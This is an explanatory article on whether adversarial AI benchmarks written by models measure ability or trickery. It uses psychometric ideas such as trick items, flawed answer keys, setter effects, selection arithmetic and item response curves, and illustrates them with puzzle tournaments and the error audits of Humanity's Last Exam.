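# Testing whether adversarial benchmarks written by models measure ability or trickery

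## What makes a question hard: ability, flaws and tricks

An adversarial benchmark is a test for AI systems built by keeping only the questions that a chosen model gets wrong. This method keeps the test difficult as models improve, and it costs little when a language model also writes the questions, but it makes low scores hard to interpret. A model may fail a question because it lacks the ability being tested, because the official answer is wrong, or because the question depends on some habit of the model that wrote it. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies measurement by tests, has methods for telling these causes apart. Psychologists developed most of these methods for school and university exams, and AI researchers have begun to apply them to tests written by models.

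In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 language models set puzzles for each other in a tournament. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the other model has to find an input that makes it return true. In one round, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote six innocent-looking lines that conceal a factoring problem. The intended divisor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a 39-digit prime. Its opponent, xAI's Grok 4.20, answered with a different number with nearly twice as many digits, and the code rejected it. Grok 4.20 was generally a capable solver and solved 79.8% of the valid puzzles it faced over the whole tournament.

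It is unclear what Grok 4.20 lacked. It may be poor at factoring large numbers, or it may have missed that the code posed a factoring problem. It may also have made less use than GPT-5.4 of Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two), which a solver can try in turn without factoring anything. The two models also faced unequal tasks, since a setter who starts from the divisor only has to multiply, while the solver has to undo the multiplication. The evidence rules out only a wrong answer key, because the tournament software ran the code on GPT-5.4's own answer and the answer passed, a check that most written questions don't allow.

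An *item* is one question with its answer key and, in multiple choice, its options. The *setter* is the person or model that writes the item, and a *solver* is a person or model that answers it. The *target model* is the model whose failure decides whether an adversarial item stays in the collection. In the factoring round, GPT-5.4 was the setter and Grok 4.20 was the solver. If someone had built a collection from every puzzle Grok 4.20 failed to solve, Grok 4.20 would also have been the target model.

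One solver's failure is weak evidence about an item, so researchers give items to a *panel*, a set of solvers whose answers are used to judge them. The results form a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each solver and a column for each item, where each entry records whether the answer was right or wrong. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *BenchBench*. They had at least six models write items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe), gave the items to a panel of ten or twelve models, and collected about 152,000 graded answers to the items that passed their quality checks.

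### Four sources of difficulty

An item can be hard because it demands the ability that the test is meant to measure. In the same tournament, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a problem that required a whole number x between 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁰ such that both x and 8x + 1 are perfect squares. If x = s² and 8x + 1 = t², then t² − 8s² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, and number theory has a method for generating every solution. The problem's code doesn't mention Pell, but GPT-5.4 found the connection and answered 2,507,180,834,294,496,361. A solver that failed would probably have lacked the number theory or not seen that it applied, and a test of mathematical reasoning should detect either weakness.

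A *flawed item* has a wrong answer key, several defensible answers, or no answer. DeepSeek's V3.2 model wrote a question that called for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117, and gave 123,456 as the solution. The question is sound. Exactly one number below 1,022,117 fits, because 1,022,117 is the product of the primes 1,009 and 1,013, and 5 shares no factor with 1,008 or 1,012. But the model made an arithmetic error, and 123,456 is not that number. The tournament software detected the error and awarded the point to the opponent. In an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, 123,456 could have gone into the answer key, and the grader would then have marked every correct answer wrong.

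Other items are sound but hard for a reason that has little to do with the subject. One puzzle, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, requires a string of letters, with no quotation marks, spaces or symbols, that returns itself when Python runs it as code. The answer is the single letter x. The checking function happens to store the solver's input under the name x, so running "x" returns the input. A comment in the puzzle encourages the solver to look instead for a quine, a program that reproduces its own text, and a quine made only of letters looks impossible. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered with an invented name and lost the round.

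This is a *trick item*, meaning a sound item whose difficulty comes mainly from something other than the ability that the test's builders say it measures. The label depends on what they say, so the puzzle would be a fair and rather good question on a test of how Python looks up names. A single failure by an old model doesn't establish that the trick would catch most solvers, and only a panel could settle that. Zheng and colleagues allow for the same distinction in their design by recording adversarial intent separately from depth of reasoning, because an adversarial item can be "shallow-but-tricky".

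Some tricks may catch only solvers that are unlike the setter. In the tournament, only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote puzzles in lambda calculus, a notation that expresses all computation as functions, and only GPT-5.5 wrote puzzles on elliptic-curve cryptography. Suppose a builder used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the sole setter and presented the result as a test of arithmetic. A simple sum in lambda calculus would be easy for models that had seen a lot of the notation in training and hard for others that were just as good at arithmetic. The test might therefore favour other Gemini models. A *setter effect* is a change in a solver's score that depends on who wrote the items, after accounting for ability and difficulty. Henniger and Poesia, however, found no sign in their tournament that models did better on puzzles from their own lab.

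### Three items with the same accuracy

A panel of models can help separate these cases if we look at which models succeeded as well as how many. For example, the panel might contain six models whose order of strength is already settled by other tests, from M1, the strongest, to M6, the weakest.

| Solver | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (strongest) | right | wrong | right |
| M2 | right | wrong | wrong |
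| M3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| M4 | wrong | right | right |
| M5 | wrong | right | right |
| M6 (weakest) | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The three items are equally hard if judged by accuracy alone. Item A separates the strong half of the panel from the weak half, as expected of an item that draws on the intended ability. On item B, the weak half does better than the strong half. A wrong answer key can cause this if the strong models agree on the true answer while the weak models make the same mistake as the setter and reach the keyed answer. A trick that works best on solvers who know a lot about the subject can also cause it.

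Success on item C has no clear relation to solver strength. Guessing, a setter effect, or an ambiguous question that solvers interpret differently would each produce such a column. If the company behind the setter also built M1, M4 and M5, sorting the rows by maker reveals a clear pattern.

Adding up the items makes the problem worse, because every model gets exactly one of A and B right. Those two items cancel out, so the ranking on the whole test depends only on item C. M4 and M5 tie with the strongest model, and M2 and M3 tie with the weakest.

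Six solvers are too few to judge a single item, though. Three right answers can be distributed among six models in 20 ways, so if strength made no difference, an item with three right answers would have a 5% chance of matching A's pattern and the same chance of matching B's. Among a thousand such items, about fifty would match each pattern by luck. Item response theory, covered in a later section, fits a curve to each item instead of comparing halves of the panel, which requires a larger panel. Even a reliable pattern like A's may not reflect the ability being tested, because strong models may also be better at seeing through tricks or following format instructions.

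An outsider with only the final scores can do none of this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, objects that evaluators routinely discard individual answers after computing the totals. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

### Construct validity

Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly. Psychologists call such a quality a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its builders intend. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, adopts psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict version, in which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores.

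The chapter then diagrams the causes of a score. Arrows run from a model's training data and architecture to its ability (θ), and from ability to the score. The properties of the items also affect the score, since a harder item lowers it at any given ability. Any systematic route from the model or the testing conditions to the score that bypasses θ threatens validity. One such route is memory, when the training data contain the test questions, and another is the format of the prompt. A setter effect adds an arrow directly from the match between setter and solver to the score.

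*Construct-irrelevant difficulty* is difficulty that comes from something other than the ability an item is meant to test. The usual classroom example is a mathematics exam written in such dense prose that it also tests reading. The puzzle tournament has a purer case, in which a solver worked out exactly the quine the setter wanted but lost the round because it wrapped the quine in formatting marks.

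Unintended shortcuts can also make an item too easy. GPT-5.5 once asked for a number that produces a given digital fingerprint when attached to a given string of data. A blind search could require checking up to 2³² candidates, but the data came from the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the famous number from memory. In another round, DeepSeek V3.2 built a puzzle around number theory but overlooked that 1 also satisfied the code, and GPT-5.5 answered 1. Both solvers scored under the rules, but neither success is much evidence that the solver had the skill the puzzle seemed to require.

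### Trick questions and test-wiseness in education

Examiners worried about trick questions long before language models existed. The Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, which summarizes a 1989 review by Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing, tells writers to avoid trick items, which mislead or deceive examinees into a wrong answer. Washington University in St. Louis reported the same advice from the psychologist Andrew Butler in *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018).

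The rule assumes that people can recognise a trick question. Roberts (1993), in *An Empirical-Study on the Nature of Trick Test Questions*, tested this in three stages. Roberts first collected definitions of trick questions, which yielded seven components, and then had students rate the importance of each. The students gave the highest ratings to the question writer's intention and the presence of more than one correct answer. Finally, students sorted statistics items, some of which Roberts had labelled beforehand as tricks. They did only slightly better than chance, and they were better at recognising the ordinary items than the tricks.

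Students did only slightly better than chance, which is a reason not to rely on inspection alone to find tricks. They also sorted the deliberate tricks about as well as the accidental ones, which suggests that a setter's intention has little effect on the wording. That is a good reason to define a trick item by the source of its difficulty, as above, rather than by the setter's intention, especially when the setter is a model. A question with several correct answers counts here as flawed.

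In 1965 Jason Millman, Carol Bishop and Robert Ebel described a related trait in the solver, *test-wiseness*, which is the capacity to exploit the features of a test or of the test situation to get a high score. They held that it is logically independent of knowledge of the subject. Their outline, which Nguyen (2003) reprints in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, has one part on techniques that work whoever wrote the test, such as budgeting time and guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty. The other part covers techniques that depend on the setter, such as answering in light of the setter's known emphases and using "consistent idiosyncrasies of the test constructor" that give the right option away. For example, one setter may make the correct answer longer than the others, while another may qualify it more carefully or tend to put it in the middle.

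This sixty-year-old description is close to the setter effect. A pupil who has sat one teacher's tests all year has information that an equally able newcomer lacks, and the teacher may not realise it. In *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, Carter (1986) gave seventh-grade pupils a test of deliberately faulty items and found them quite proficient at working out answers from the clues in them. Teachers' comments suggested that they did not know they were giving such clues. The US medical examiners' board (NBME, 2003) makes a similar complaint about true/false items in its item-writing guide, saying that examinees too often have to guess what the writer had in mind.

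Researchers disagree about whether test-wiseness is separate from ability. Nguyen points out that some techniques in the 1965 outline, such as eliminating options one knows to be wrong, require knowledge of the subject. Other researchers whom Nguyen reviews regard test-wiseness as a by-product of general mental ability, and if they are right, there is less reason to correct for it in a test of general ability. The argument has some force for elimination and sensible guessing, but it is much weaker for familiarity with one test writer's habits, because that advantage disappears when someone else writes the test.

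### From human setters to model setters

The setters of the first adversarial benchmarks for language models were people. For collections such as ANLI and AdversarialQA, they wrote questions meant to defeat a particular model. In DynaBench, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* describes, people keep writing new items that fool current models. Good human questions are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, had a prize pool of $500,000 to attract them, whereas Henniger and Poesia spent about $2,400 on their entire tournament. Zheng and colleagues therefore see benchmark-making as moving from experts, through joint work by people and models, to models alone. Their own setters wrote 16,669 items, about a quarter of them after being told to write something harder or closer to an edge case that was still precise and unambiguous. When one model writes hundreds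 or thousands of items, any habit it has can recur throughout the test, and some solvers may share that habit because they come from the same company or learned from much the same data.

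## How adversarial questions are produced and what selection does to them

Builders of adversarial benchmarks collect questions in a loop. A setter writes a question and its answer key, the target model answers, and the builder keeps the question if the answer doesn't match the key. The setter then tries again, often after reading the target's reply. This process doesn't check the key, so if the key is wrong and the target answers correctly, the builder keeps the flawed question along with those that were too hard for the target and those that tricked it. The mix of these three kinds depends on who writes the questions, how many models screen them and how many times each model answers, and much of it can be predicted with simple arithmetic.

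### Human setters and screening models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 academics and other experts. Its organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, asked each contributor for a question, an answer and a written justification, and had several models attempt the question before any person reviewed it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the screening rules in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A question with an exact answer passed only if every screening model got it wrong. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two smaller or earlier versions of o1 if the question had no image. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. If a model reached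 the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 defeated the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the question writers refine these and narrowed them to 6,000 candidates. Organisers and experts then picked the final questions and held some back as a private set. The best questions won $5,000 each, but only questions that had beaten the models were eligible for a prize.

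### AutoBencher

A model can do the setter's work for far less money. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, used GPT-4 as the setter and had it search for topics on which another model did badly. Each run started from a broad field such as history, and went through eight rounds:

1. The setter proposed five topics, and the program dropped any whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 500,000 views.
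2. The setter wrote 50 questions on each remaining topic with the relevant Wikipedia articles in front of it, and took the keys from the articles. For mathematics, it wrote Python code and used the output as the key.
3. The target answered without the articles or the code.
4. The program added each topic and the target's accuracy on it to a log, which the setter read before proposing five more topics.

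After the last round, the program scored every topic on a panel of models and chose the one with the highest weighted sum of difficulty, separation and novelty. Difficulty was the error rate of the best model. Separation was the average distance between a model's accuracy and the panel's mean accuracy. Novelty was high when the ranking of the models differed from what older benchmarks would predict. The setter then wrote a larger set of new questions on the winning topic. A run cost about $15.

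The best model's error rate was 10% on existing human-written history questions and 44% on those found by AutoBencher's search. When the setter had no log of the target's earlier failures, the error rate was only 26%, so much of the extra difficulty came from that log.

### SSP-Bench and other successors

Later generators select questions more finely. *ArenaBencher* (2025) instructs a model to rewrite an existing question into several new ones that test the same capability at a similar difficulty, and to learn from examples how to make them more effective. The same model also supplies the expected answers.

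*SSP-Bench* (2026) generates tests of safety, privacy, factual accuracy and over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil object that AutoBencher gives all the questions on a topic one difficulty score and optimizes for a single target. Their own system evaluates each item separately and uses three panels of models for different jobs.

For factual questions, the setter picks subtopics likely to fall in a desired range of difficulty, and the program fetches passages from Wikipedia. The setter writes questions whose answers follow from the passages, and automatic checks reject items that are off topic, unsupported by the passage or badly written. A *steering panel* of small models then answers the questions, and the setter uses the results to look for topics where the pool lacks informative items.

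Once the pool is large enough, an *evaluation panel* of other models answers every item in it. If a share p of the panel answers an item correctly, its difficulty is 1 − p and its separability is p(1 − p), which is highest when half the panel succeeds. The program builds the benchmark one item at a time, giving separability the most weight but also favouring items that differ from each other and from existing tests. The final ranking comes from a *testing panel* that was not used to choose the items.

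The choice of small models for steering made little difference to the final ranking. When Deniz and colleagues replaced them with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and regenerated the safety test, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original. The steering models only guide the writing of the items, and other models choose which items to keep.

### Why flawed items accumulate

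Suppose setters propose 1,000 items, 5% of them flawed. The target misses 10% of the sound items and 95% of the flawed ones, since its answers rarely match the wrong keys. A stronger target would miss only 2% of the sound items but would still miss 95% of the flawed ones.

| | Proposed | Kept after a target that misses 10% of sound items | Kept after a target that misses 2% of sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
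| Flawed items | 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Sound items | 950 | 95 | 19 |
| Flawed share | 5% | 33% | 71% |

In general, if f is the flawed share of the proposals and the target misses a share m₁ of flawed items and m₀ of sound ones, then

flawed share of kept items = f·m₁ / (f·m₁ + (1 − f)·m₀).

Selection multiplies the odds that an item is flawed by m₁/m₀. The odds start at 1 to 19. The weaker target multiplies them by 9.5, which gives 1 to 2, and the stronger one by 47.5, which gives 5 to 2. As a target gets closer to answering every sound item correctly, almost all the items it misses are flawed.

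A solver that knew every true answer would score about 67% on the first collection and 29% on the second. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the second collection was much harder, though both came from the same proposals. If checking the keys before the screening cut the flawed share of proposals from 5% to 1%, the flawed share of the stronger target's collection would fall from 71% to 32%.

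The same formula applies to any type of item that the target misses unusually often, including trick items. If a tenth of the sound proposals are tricks, and the target misses half of those but only 10% of the rest, tricks make up 36% of the sound items that remain after selection. Selection can also shift the subject matter. In SSP-Bench's factual pool, solvers missed 31.7% of questions with numerical or statistical answers but fewer than 9% of those asking for a year, decade or historical period. A builder who started with equal numbers of both and kept only the questions solvers missed would get a test that was more than three-quarters numerical or statistical.

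AutoBencher avoided most of this enrichment, even though it searched for failures. Human raters found errors in 5% of its questions, with the highest rate, 7.2%, in science. This is partly because its answer keys came from articles and code. It also selected a topic first and then wrote new questions on it, so individual questions weren't chosen because models got them wrong. Flaws could accumulate only if some topics produced more of them than others. Still, one question that Li and colleagues print asks what happened to the ammonoids, a group of extinct molluscs, during the Permian–Triassic extinction, and the key describes an extinction pulse ten million years before the main event. A solver that described the main event could be marked wrong.

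### The effect of a single trial

Language models usually give varying answers to the same question, so a single failure may be bad luck. If the target solves each of 1,000 sound items 80% of the time and gets one try at each, it misses about 200, and the builder keeps those. On a rerun, the target solves about 160 of the 200, or 80%, because they are no harder than the 800 the builder threw away. It originally scored zero on the 200 only because the builder selected the items it had missed.

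Even very easy questions can pass such a screen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains prompts that people find simple, and the five best models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try. If a model solves each of 10,000 questions 97% of the time, it would fail about 300 of them on a single try and solve nearly all of those on a second.

Keeping an item only if the target fails it several times would remove most of the lucky survivors, but it would also increase the share of flawed items. Three trials would reduce the 200 lucky survivors to about eight. To see the effect on flawed items, suppose the weaker target in the table had a 90% chance of solving each of the 95 sound items it missed. A second trial would remove all but 9.5 of them, while a target that disagreed with a wrong key once would probably do so again. The flawed share would rise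 from 33% to 83%. Requiring several different models to fail has a similar effect, to the extent that they fail on different sound items. Builders who repeat the trials therefore have more reason to check the survivors' keys.

### Choosing items by how well they separate models

Some builders want items that only some models in a panel get right, since an item that every model misses can't help rank them. But selecting such items introduces luck in another form. As the earlier six-model example showed, the three strongest models will be the ones that succeed on about 50 of every 1,000 items that exactly three models get right, even if strength makes no difference. A builder who selects those 50 can report that the strong half of the panel scored 100% and the weak half 0%, though the expected gap between the halves would be zero with six new models.

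Real items do differ in discrimination (a), so the inflation is usually partial. The discrimination that a builder observes is the true value plus an error that depends on which models were in the panel and how they happened to answer. Items with high observed values tend to have high true values and also errors in their favour. If both parts follow a normal distribution, then

expected true a = average a + r × (observed a − average a),

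where r is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed ones. If half the observed variance is error, r is 0.5, and an item that appears to exceed the average by 1.0 exceeds it by only 0.5 in expectation. Small panels have more error and a lower r, so their best-looking items disappoint more.

Held-out models correct this because their errors could not influence the selection. The builder selects items with one panel of models and uses another to measure how well those items separate models. Deniz and colleagues did this with a testing panel that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and compared their selected items with random subsets of the same size. On the selected safety items, 94% of pairs of models differed by more than one percentage point, against 85% on random ones. For factual questions the figures were 86% and 82%, and choosing by difficulty alone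 also gave 86%. Some of the separation was therefore real, but the elaborate selection gained little for factual questions. The correction would be more convincing if the two panels shared no model families. The testing panel also included newer Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and earlier models from those families had been used to select the items.

Testing questions on held-out models corrects only for luck. In the previous section's table, half of the panel answered each of the three items correctly, so all three have the maximum separability of 0.25. This includes item B, on which the weak models did better than the strong ones. If they did better because B's answer key is wrong, B will also separate new models in the wrong direction. A measure of disagreement such as p(1 − p) can't detect this because it doesn't depend on which models succeeded.

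AutoBencher's novelty term rewards some reversals in model rankings. On its questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, Google's Gemini Pro ranked 16th, down from an average of sixth in economics, while the small open model OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to second. Li and colleagues count this as a discovered gap in Gemini Pro's knowledge, and it may be one. But AutoBencher selects for such reversals, so new questions on the topic, with independently checked answer keys, would test a claim about one model better than new models would.

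### Humanity's Last Exam as a test of the arithmetic

The single-trial effect was small in HLE. The four main screening models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished exam, although they had failed nearly all the questions during screening. The makers attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers. If the models had missed most of the questions by chance during screening, they would have scored far higher on the finished exam. Requiring four to six models to fail the same question presumably removed most of the questions that a model had missed by chance.

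That same requirement favours questions with wrong answer keys. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI did not expect reviewers to fully verify each answer's justification, and relied on a bug bounty after release to find the main errors. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using experts and its own software. It concluded that published research directly conflicted with about 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* covered the audit and FutureHouse's smaller, vetted version of the set.

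FutureHouse blamed the incentive to defeat models, and some of its examples support that explanation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of its atoms, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and published tables of noble gases on Earth omit it. The setter may have intended a trick. A model that named one of the gases in those tables would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get into the exam.

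The makers had run their own audits before releasing the exam. Students from leading US universities worked through a sample of 200 questions, and the makers revised the set and repeated the process with another 200. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. After FutureHouse's audit, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions separately and found 18%, which rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to reject a question. They argue that FutureHouse's method was close to this single-reviewer rule, that some answers rest on laboratory experience that outsiders can't look up, and that some multiple-choice items ask only for the most plausible option. The single-reviewer rule could explain up to seven of the eleven points between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

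Enrichment can produce error rates this high even if setters are careful. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts survived the models. If 5% of the attempts had been flawed and 95% of those had survived, flawed questions would have made up about 26% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. At the same survival rate, and if reviewers had corrected nothing, a final error rate of 15.4% would require only 3% of the attempts to be flawed, and a rate of 29% would require about 6%. These figures are rough because a setter could make several attempts at one question and the review must have removed some errors.

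The prediction about stronger models matters more today. When o1 missed 92% of the exam, disputed questions could account for only about a sixth of its misses. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If 15.4% of the answers are still in dispute and the model misses 95% of those questions, they account for more than half of its remaining misses. The real share could be lower, because the exam's makers have corrected some answers and a model may have learned the published answers, including wrong ones. Even so, readers can no longer treat the gap between 74% and 100% as a measure of missing ability unless someone checks the questions the model missed.

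Several groups have tried to fix the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked and revised it in *HLE-Verified*. The exam's original makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now uses that set in its main index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists the original exam under legacy evaluations. In October 2026 the firm reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. Correcting answer keys reduces the number of flawed questions, but a builder who starts from the finished exam can't recover the sound questions that were removed by model screening. Checking the keys also won't catch a trick question whose key is correct.

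### Benchmarks in Leipzig

In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) used a milder screen. They collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 contributors, most of them at a three-day workshop. The organisers accepted a question if at most three of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered it correctly.

This rule lets in questions that some models can solve, and a correct answer from a model is evidence that the answer key is right. The guidelines strengthened that evidence by requiring answers that nobody could guess, although contributors sometimes found this hard. Of the final 100 questions, 59 were solved by at least one of the five models. HLE accepted exact-answer questions only if every model failed them, so those questions entered the benchmark without this evidence for their keys.

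The guidelines also barred some tricks. A question did not qualify if the models failed only because of a trivial misreading, such as taking a variable called π for the number π. It also could not depend on unpublished results or be complex only because it required a long calculation. Two models checked each question against the guidelines before the five attempted it. A ban on tricks relies on someone recognising them, which Roberts's students did poorly, but it at least removes the reward for obvious ones.

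Contributors wrote out a full solution only after their question had passed the screen, and several then discovered that their answer was wrong. Later checks, some by AI, led the organisers to remove three questions and correct the answers to four others. Three of the corrected answers matched what GPT-5.5 Pro had given. At least seven of about 103 questions therefore had a serious error after passing the screen. That rate is lower than HLE's, though the subjects and audits differ too much for a fair comparison. Research mathematics is error-prone in any case. Stump and colleagues note that the research group Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark.

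The Leipzig team also measured how much the result of a single attempt depends on chance. After the workshop, three of the models attempted every question 20 times. GPT-5.5 solved 27 questions every time, 25 never, and the other 48 only some of the time. Its score rose from 44% in the original single attempt to 52% across the later runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 15% to 20% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13% to 15%. Selecting questions on a single attempt should produce a rise like this, and a lenient screen should keep it small, but differences in setup between the two sets of runs could also have contributed.

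In September 2026, seven newer models tried each question once, and two of them also ran in a slower "Pro" mode. Nearly all had access to web search and code. The best solved 91 questions, and there were only four that none of them solved. Weaker models had solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 tries.

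## Item response curves: does a question separate strong models from weak ones?

The classical check on whether stronger models do better on an item is the *item-rest correlation*. Each solver has a result on the item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and a *rest score*, which is the number of other items it got right. The item-rest correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two across the panel, and it equals

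r = √(p(1 − p)) × (M₁ − M₀) / s.

Here p is the share of solvers that got the item right, M₁ is their mean rest score, M₀ is the mean rest score of the other solvers, and s is the standard deviation of all the rest scores. The correlation is positive if solvers that get the item right tend to do better on the rest of the test. The rest score excludes the item because the item would otherwise correlate with itself. In a test made of ten independent coin tosses, for example, each toss has a correlation of about 0.32 with the total number of heads.

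*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies the statistic to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more wrong options per item. The MMLU panel had 66 models from before November 2023, and the MMLU-Pro panel had 72 models from after June 2024. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam missed them. The averages depend heavily on how hard the items were:

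| Models answering correctly | MMLU items | Mean correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The hardest items were the worst at separating strong models from weak ones. Random guessing among MMLU's four options would succeed 25% of the time, so when fewer than 20% of models answer an item correctly, something has probably drawn them away from the keyed answer, perhaps a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Adversarial selection favours these items.

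A clearly negative correlation can't occur in a test where success on every item depends on a single ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove this by assuming that the chance of success rises with ability on every item and that, among models of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Stronger models are then more likely than weaker ones to get each item right, so the covariance between any two items can't be negative. Neither can the covariance between an item and the rest score, which is the sum of the other items. If a negative correlation is too large to be due to chance, one of the assumptions has failed. Often stronger models really do worse on the item, but the test may also mix several abilities that work against each other.

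### The item curve

A correlation describes an item and a panel together. An item that separates beginners from everyone else looks excellent in a mixed panel and useless in a panel of experts. Item response theory instead describes the item by a curve. In the *two-parameter model*, a solver of ability θ answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b sets the position of the curve, since a solver with θ = b has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises at that point, and if a is negative, the curve falls. The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, gives every item the same a.

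Two items of difficulty 1 show what a does. One has a = 2 and the other has a = 0.2.

| Ability θ | Chance, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 | Chance, a = 0.2 | Information, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 | 45% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 55% | 0.010 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 65% | 0.009 |

Suppose a solver at θ = 0 and another at θ = 2 each try both items. On the steep item, the weaker solver does at least as well as the stronger one about 22% of the time. On the flat item, this happens 70% of the time, so the result gives little evidence of which solver is better.

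The information columns give the *Fisher information*, which measures how much one answer narrows down θ. In the two-parameter model it equals a²P(1 − P). At θ = 1 it is 1.0 for the steep item and 0.01 for the flat one. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. At θ = 1, a standard error of 0.2 would therefore take 25 items like the steep one or 2,500 like the flat one.

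An item's information also depends on the solver's ability. At θ = 4, nearly every solver gets the steep item right, so it is almost as uninformative as the flat one. To rank the strongest models, an item therefore needs a difficulty near their abilities as well as a high *a*.

Multiple-choice items need a further adjustment, because even a very weak solver can guess correctly. The *three-parameter model* adds a lower limit c, and the *four-parameter model* adds an upper limit d as well:

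P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model, and also setting c = 0 gives the two-parameter model. With c = 0.25 and d = 1, a solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The steep item's information at that point drops from 1.0 to 0.6 because some right answers are lucky guesses. M. A. Barton and Frederic Lord proposed the upper limit, d, in a 1981 report that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites. The limit allows for items that even very able solvers sometimes miss, so a low d may be a sign of a faulty answer key.

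### Fitting the curves

Researchers observe only the response matrix, so they have to estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from it. For any proposed set of values, the item response model gives each right answer a probability P and each wrong answer 1 − P. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole matrix gives the *likelihood*, and fitting means searching for values that make it high.

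Maximising the likelihood over all abilities and item parameters at once leaves errors in a and b that don't disappear as the panel grows, because each extra model adds another unknown θ. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open models on all 14,042 MMLU items. They avoided this problem by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution, averaging over that distribution, and using mild priors on a and b. The estimated abilities ran from −2.0 to 3.1 and the difficulties from −5.0 to 7.1. A difficulty of 7 is far above the estimated ability of every model in the panel, so its exact value is an extrapolation.

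The numbers on the θ scale are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of that panel, and the same item would have a lower difficulty if the panel were stronger. Even the direction of the scale is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of every θ, a and b produces the same probabilities, so analysts can't tell from the answers alone which end is the strong one.

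A common solution is to require *a* to be positive. Paquin and Jain do this, as does *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), which fits two-parameter curves to the results of 102 language models. The restriction makes sense for well-made exams, but it can hide the items that an audit most needs to find. In the earlier six-model example, the weak models got item B right and the strong ones got it wrong. This restriction would give B an *a* close to zero, so B would look merely uninformative. An analyst who wants to find reversed items has to allow negative values or check the sign of the correlation first.

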